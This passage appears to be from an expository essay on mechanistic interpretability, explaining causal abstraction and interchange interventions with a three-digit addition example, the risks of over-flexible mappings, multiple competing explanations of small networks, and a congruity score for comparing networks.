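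A matched intervention gets around some of these difficulties by testing the inside of a system directly. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms networks use, often do this with a method called causal abstraction. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain it with a network that adds three digits. The method has four steps:

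1. Propose an algorithm. For example, the network might first add a and b and then add c to the result: (a + b) + c.
2. Map the algorithm's variables to activity in the network. Here, the researcher picks a group of units that might store a + b.
3. Run the network on one input, but replace the activity of those units with the activity they have for a second input.
4. Check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts, and repeat with many pairs of inputs.

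Suppose the first input is (1, 2, 3), for which the network normally outputs 6, and the second is (4, 6, 9). If the chosen units store a + b, the swap replaces 1 + 2 = 3 with 4 + 6 = 10. The network should then add the third number from the first input, 3, and output 13. Other hypotheses about those units predict other outputs.

| What the chosen units store | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 10 + 3 = 13 |
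| b + c | 1 + 15 = 16 |
| a + c | 13 + 2 = 15 |
| a alone | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The whole sum | 19 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 |

The researcher has to choose the inputs carefully. Geiger and colleagues use (4, 5, 6) as the second input, which gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Storing b + c or a + c would also give 12, because each number in the second input is 3 more than its counterpart in the first, so this swap alone can't show which sum the network stores. With digits from 0 to 9 there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs, and a computer can test them all on a small network. The researcher also has to find units that store c and test them in the same way.

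The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, which *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines as the proportion of pairs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

Geiger and colleagues contrast this with probing, in which a researcher trains a small program to read a quantity from a network's activity. A probe can find information that the network never uses. For example, the height of the weight in a pendulum clock shows how many hours have passed since someone last wound the clock. But raising the weight doesn't turn the hands back, so the clock doesn't use the weight's height to keep track of the time.

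Real networks can be less tidy than the example. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained the language model GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without errors. Up to the fourth of its 12 layers, it stored the numbers separately, and by the eleventh it had the complete sum. In between, (a + b) + c fitted only partially. It still fitted better than the other two orders, probably because the model processes the numbers from left to right and has no access to c when it processes b.

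Pîslar and colleagues suggest that the network does different things for different inputs, so they combined several simple algorithms, each covering some inputs. In their tests, the hypothesis that some activity carries the whole sum also scored perfectly in every layer, but this shows little because the hypothesis doesn't specify any intermediate steps.

To compare two networks, a researcher can look for the same intermediate result in both. If swapping the value of a + b has the predicted effect in each network, and swapping c does too, the networks share an algorithm at the level of detail of (a + b) + c. They may still compute a + b in quite different ways, just as the two clocks both count beats but produce them differently.

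### Reading too much into a network

Networks often spread information over many units, so the quantity a + b may appear only in a combination of them. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a search for such combinations, but searching this way also makes it easier to find a misleading match.

Suppose one unit stores a + b + c and supplies the network's output, while a second stores a + b − c and has no effect on anything. For (1, 2, 3), the two units hold 6 and 0. Their average is 3, which is a + b. Half their difference is also 3, which is c. For (4, 6, 9), they hold 19 and 1, and their average is 10, which is again a + b.

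If the researcher changes the average from 3 to 10 and leaves the difference alone, the first unit becomes 13 and the network outputs 13. The first unit already holds the complete sum, and the network adds nothing afterwards. The test still succeeds for every pair of inputs, wrongly suggesting that the network stores a + b in the average and adds c later. This match depends on a unit that the network doesn't use.

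More flexible combinations make the problem worse. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if researchers may use any reversible formula to translate a network's activity into an algorithm's variables, they can match any algorithm to any network. The proof mainly assumes that no layer loses information about the input, that some activity in each layer can produce any required output, and that the network does the task correctly. A flexible enough formula can then recover the original input, work out what the algorithm would do and find activity that makes the network give that answer. In that case, the formula carries out the algorithm that the researcher attributes to the network. Searle's wall, which could run any program if an observer grouped its molecules suitably, raises much the same problem.

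Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used sentences in which one person gives something to another, and a language model has to name the recipient. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks which of the two people is the giver and chooses the other. With a flexible formula, the algorithm perfectly matched even untrained Pythia language models, whose connection strengths were still random. Those models couldn't do the task at all, so they can't have been using the algorithm.

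One precaution is to allow only linear formulas, which can rotate or mix activity but can't do much calculation. In the largest Pythia model the researchers tested, the linear match came close to perfect only once training was complete. Restricting formulas this way seems sensible, but Sutter and colleagues had no principled way to justify it, because some networks seem to store information in non-linear ways. The restriction also wouldn't rule out the unused unit in the addition example, since an average is linear.

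Another precaution is to test the formula on new material. The match broke down when the test sentences contained names that the formula had not been trained on. Sutter and colleagues' theorem guarantees a perfect match, but they call this an extreme form of overfitting, in which a formula fits its examples without capturing anything more general.

### Several explanations for one network

Even without such flexible formulas, more than one algorithm can fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks so that they could list the possible explanations, not just the first one that worked. One network computed exclusive or, which is 1 if its two inputs differ. It could do this in several ways, for example by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking whether the first is 1 and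 the second 0, or the first 0 and the second 1.

The network had only two hidden layers of three units each. The researchers tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto the network with a perfect interchange score, including some for each algorithm. They also started from the network and looked for circuits, or parts that could do the task alone. They found 85 and could interpret each in about 536 ways on average. Most of these explanations were incompatible, because they proposed different algorithms or put the same one in different places.

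As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the typical number of circuit interpretations of a network rose from 38 to about 910,000. Training a network on more tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. This gives some support to Cao and Yamins's idea that demanding tasks leave fewer solutions, although the networks were tiny and the solutions counted were interpretations of a single network.

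These results make any two systems harder to compare. If one network fits both algorithm A and algorithm B, finding that another network fits A doesn't show that the two work alike. And if one researcher explains the first network with A and another explains the second with B, that doesn't show that the networks differ, because each may fit both algorithms. This may partly explain why researchers disagree about the Clock and Pizza networks.

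Méloux and colleagues consider whether having several explanations is a problem. An engineer may be content with any explanation that predicts what the network will do and shows how to change it. Someone who claims that a network and a person share a mechanism needs more, since the claim is about what happens in both. The researchers suggest that a stricter test should account for all the network's activity, including the parts an explanation leaves out. In the addition example, that would mean explaining what the second unit does. They acknowledge that large language models may have fewer competing explanations than their small networks, but think that anyone who expects this should have to show why.

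### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva's *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (March 2026) starts from the principle that two explanations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Their method therefore compares families of networks instead of individual explanations, and it doesn't require choosing an explanation first.

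The researchers first identify parts of each network that don't affect how it does the task. They alter those parts to produce variants that should still work the same way as the original. They then measure how similar two networks are by how well a linear formula converts one's internal activity into the other's. Each original network should be about as similar to the other original as to its own variants if the two work alike, and more similar to its own variants if they work differently.

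Each round of the test makes two comparisons, one for each network. Let n be the number of rounds and s the number of comparisons in which a network is at least as similar to its own variant as to the other network. The score, called congruity, is

1 − |s/n − 1|

Ten rounds give 20 comparisons. If the networks' own variants win all 20, then s/n = 2 and the score is 0. If they win ten, the other network is no easier to tell apart than another variant, and the score is 1. If they win 16, the score is 0.4.

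Sun and Toneva first tried the method on networks whose algorithms they had written themselves. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their six solutions sorted the list and checked the result, and the other two used counting to detect duplicates. They made 100 variants of each solution, all at least 96 per cent accurate. Networks with the same solution had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting solutions but only 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions, so the score also reflected the similarity between different ways of sorting.

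They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of working out who received the mango. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. The average congruity was 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between them. The method gave unexpectedly high scores to two pairs of models from different families, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why.

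This is better than treating any high similarity score as a match, because the variants show how similar two networks should be if they work alike. But the method relies on researchers correctly identifying the parts that don't matter. For the language models, they took these from the earlier studies of circuits. If they alter a part that does matter, the variants no longer give the right benchmark. The method could also miss a similarity that a linear formula can't capture.

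For now, the method also works only on systems that researchers can alter freely. They could compare a network's activity with recordings from a person's brain, but they couldn't make a hundred variants of that brain by changing parts that don't matter. The nearest substitute is other people's brains, which Höfling and colleagues used as their standard when they tested vision networks. But nobody has checked that those people all see by the same algorithm.
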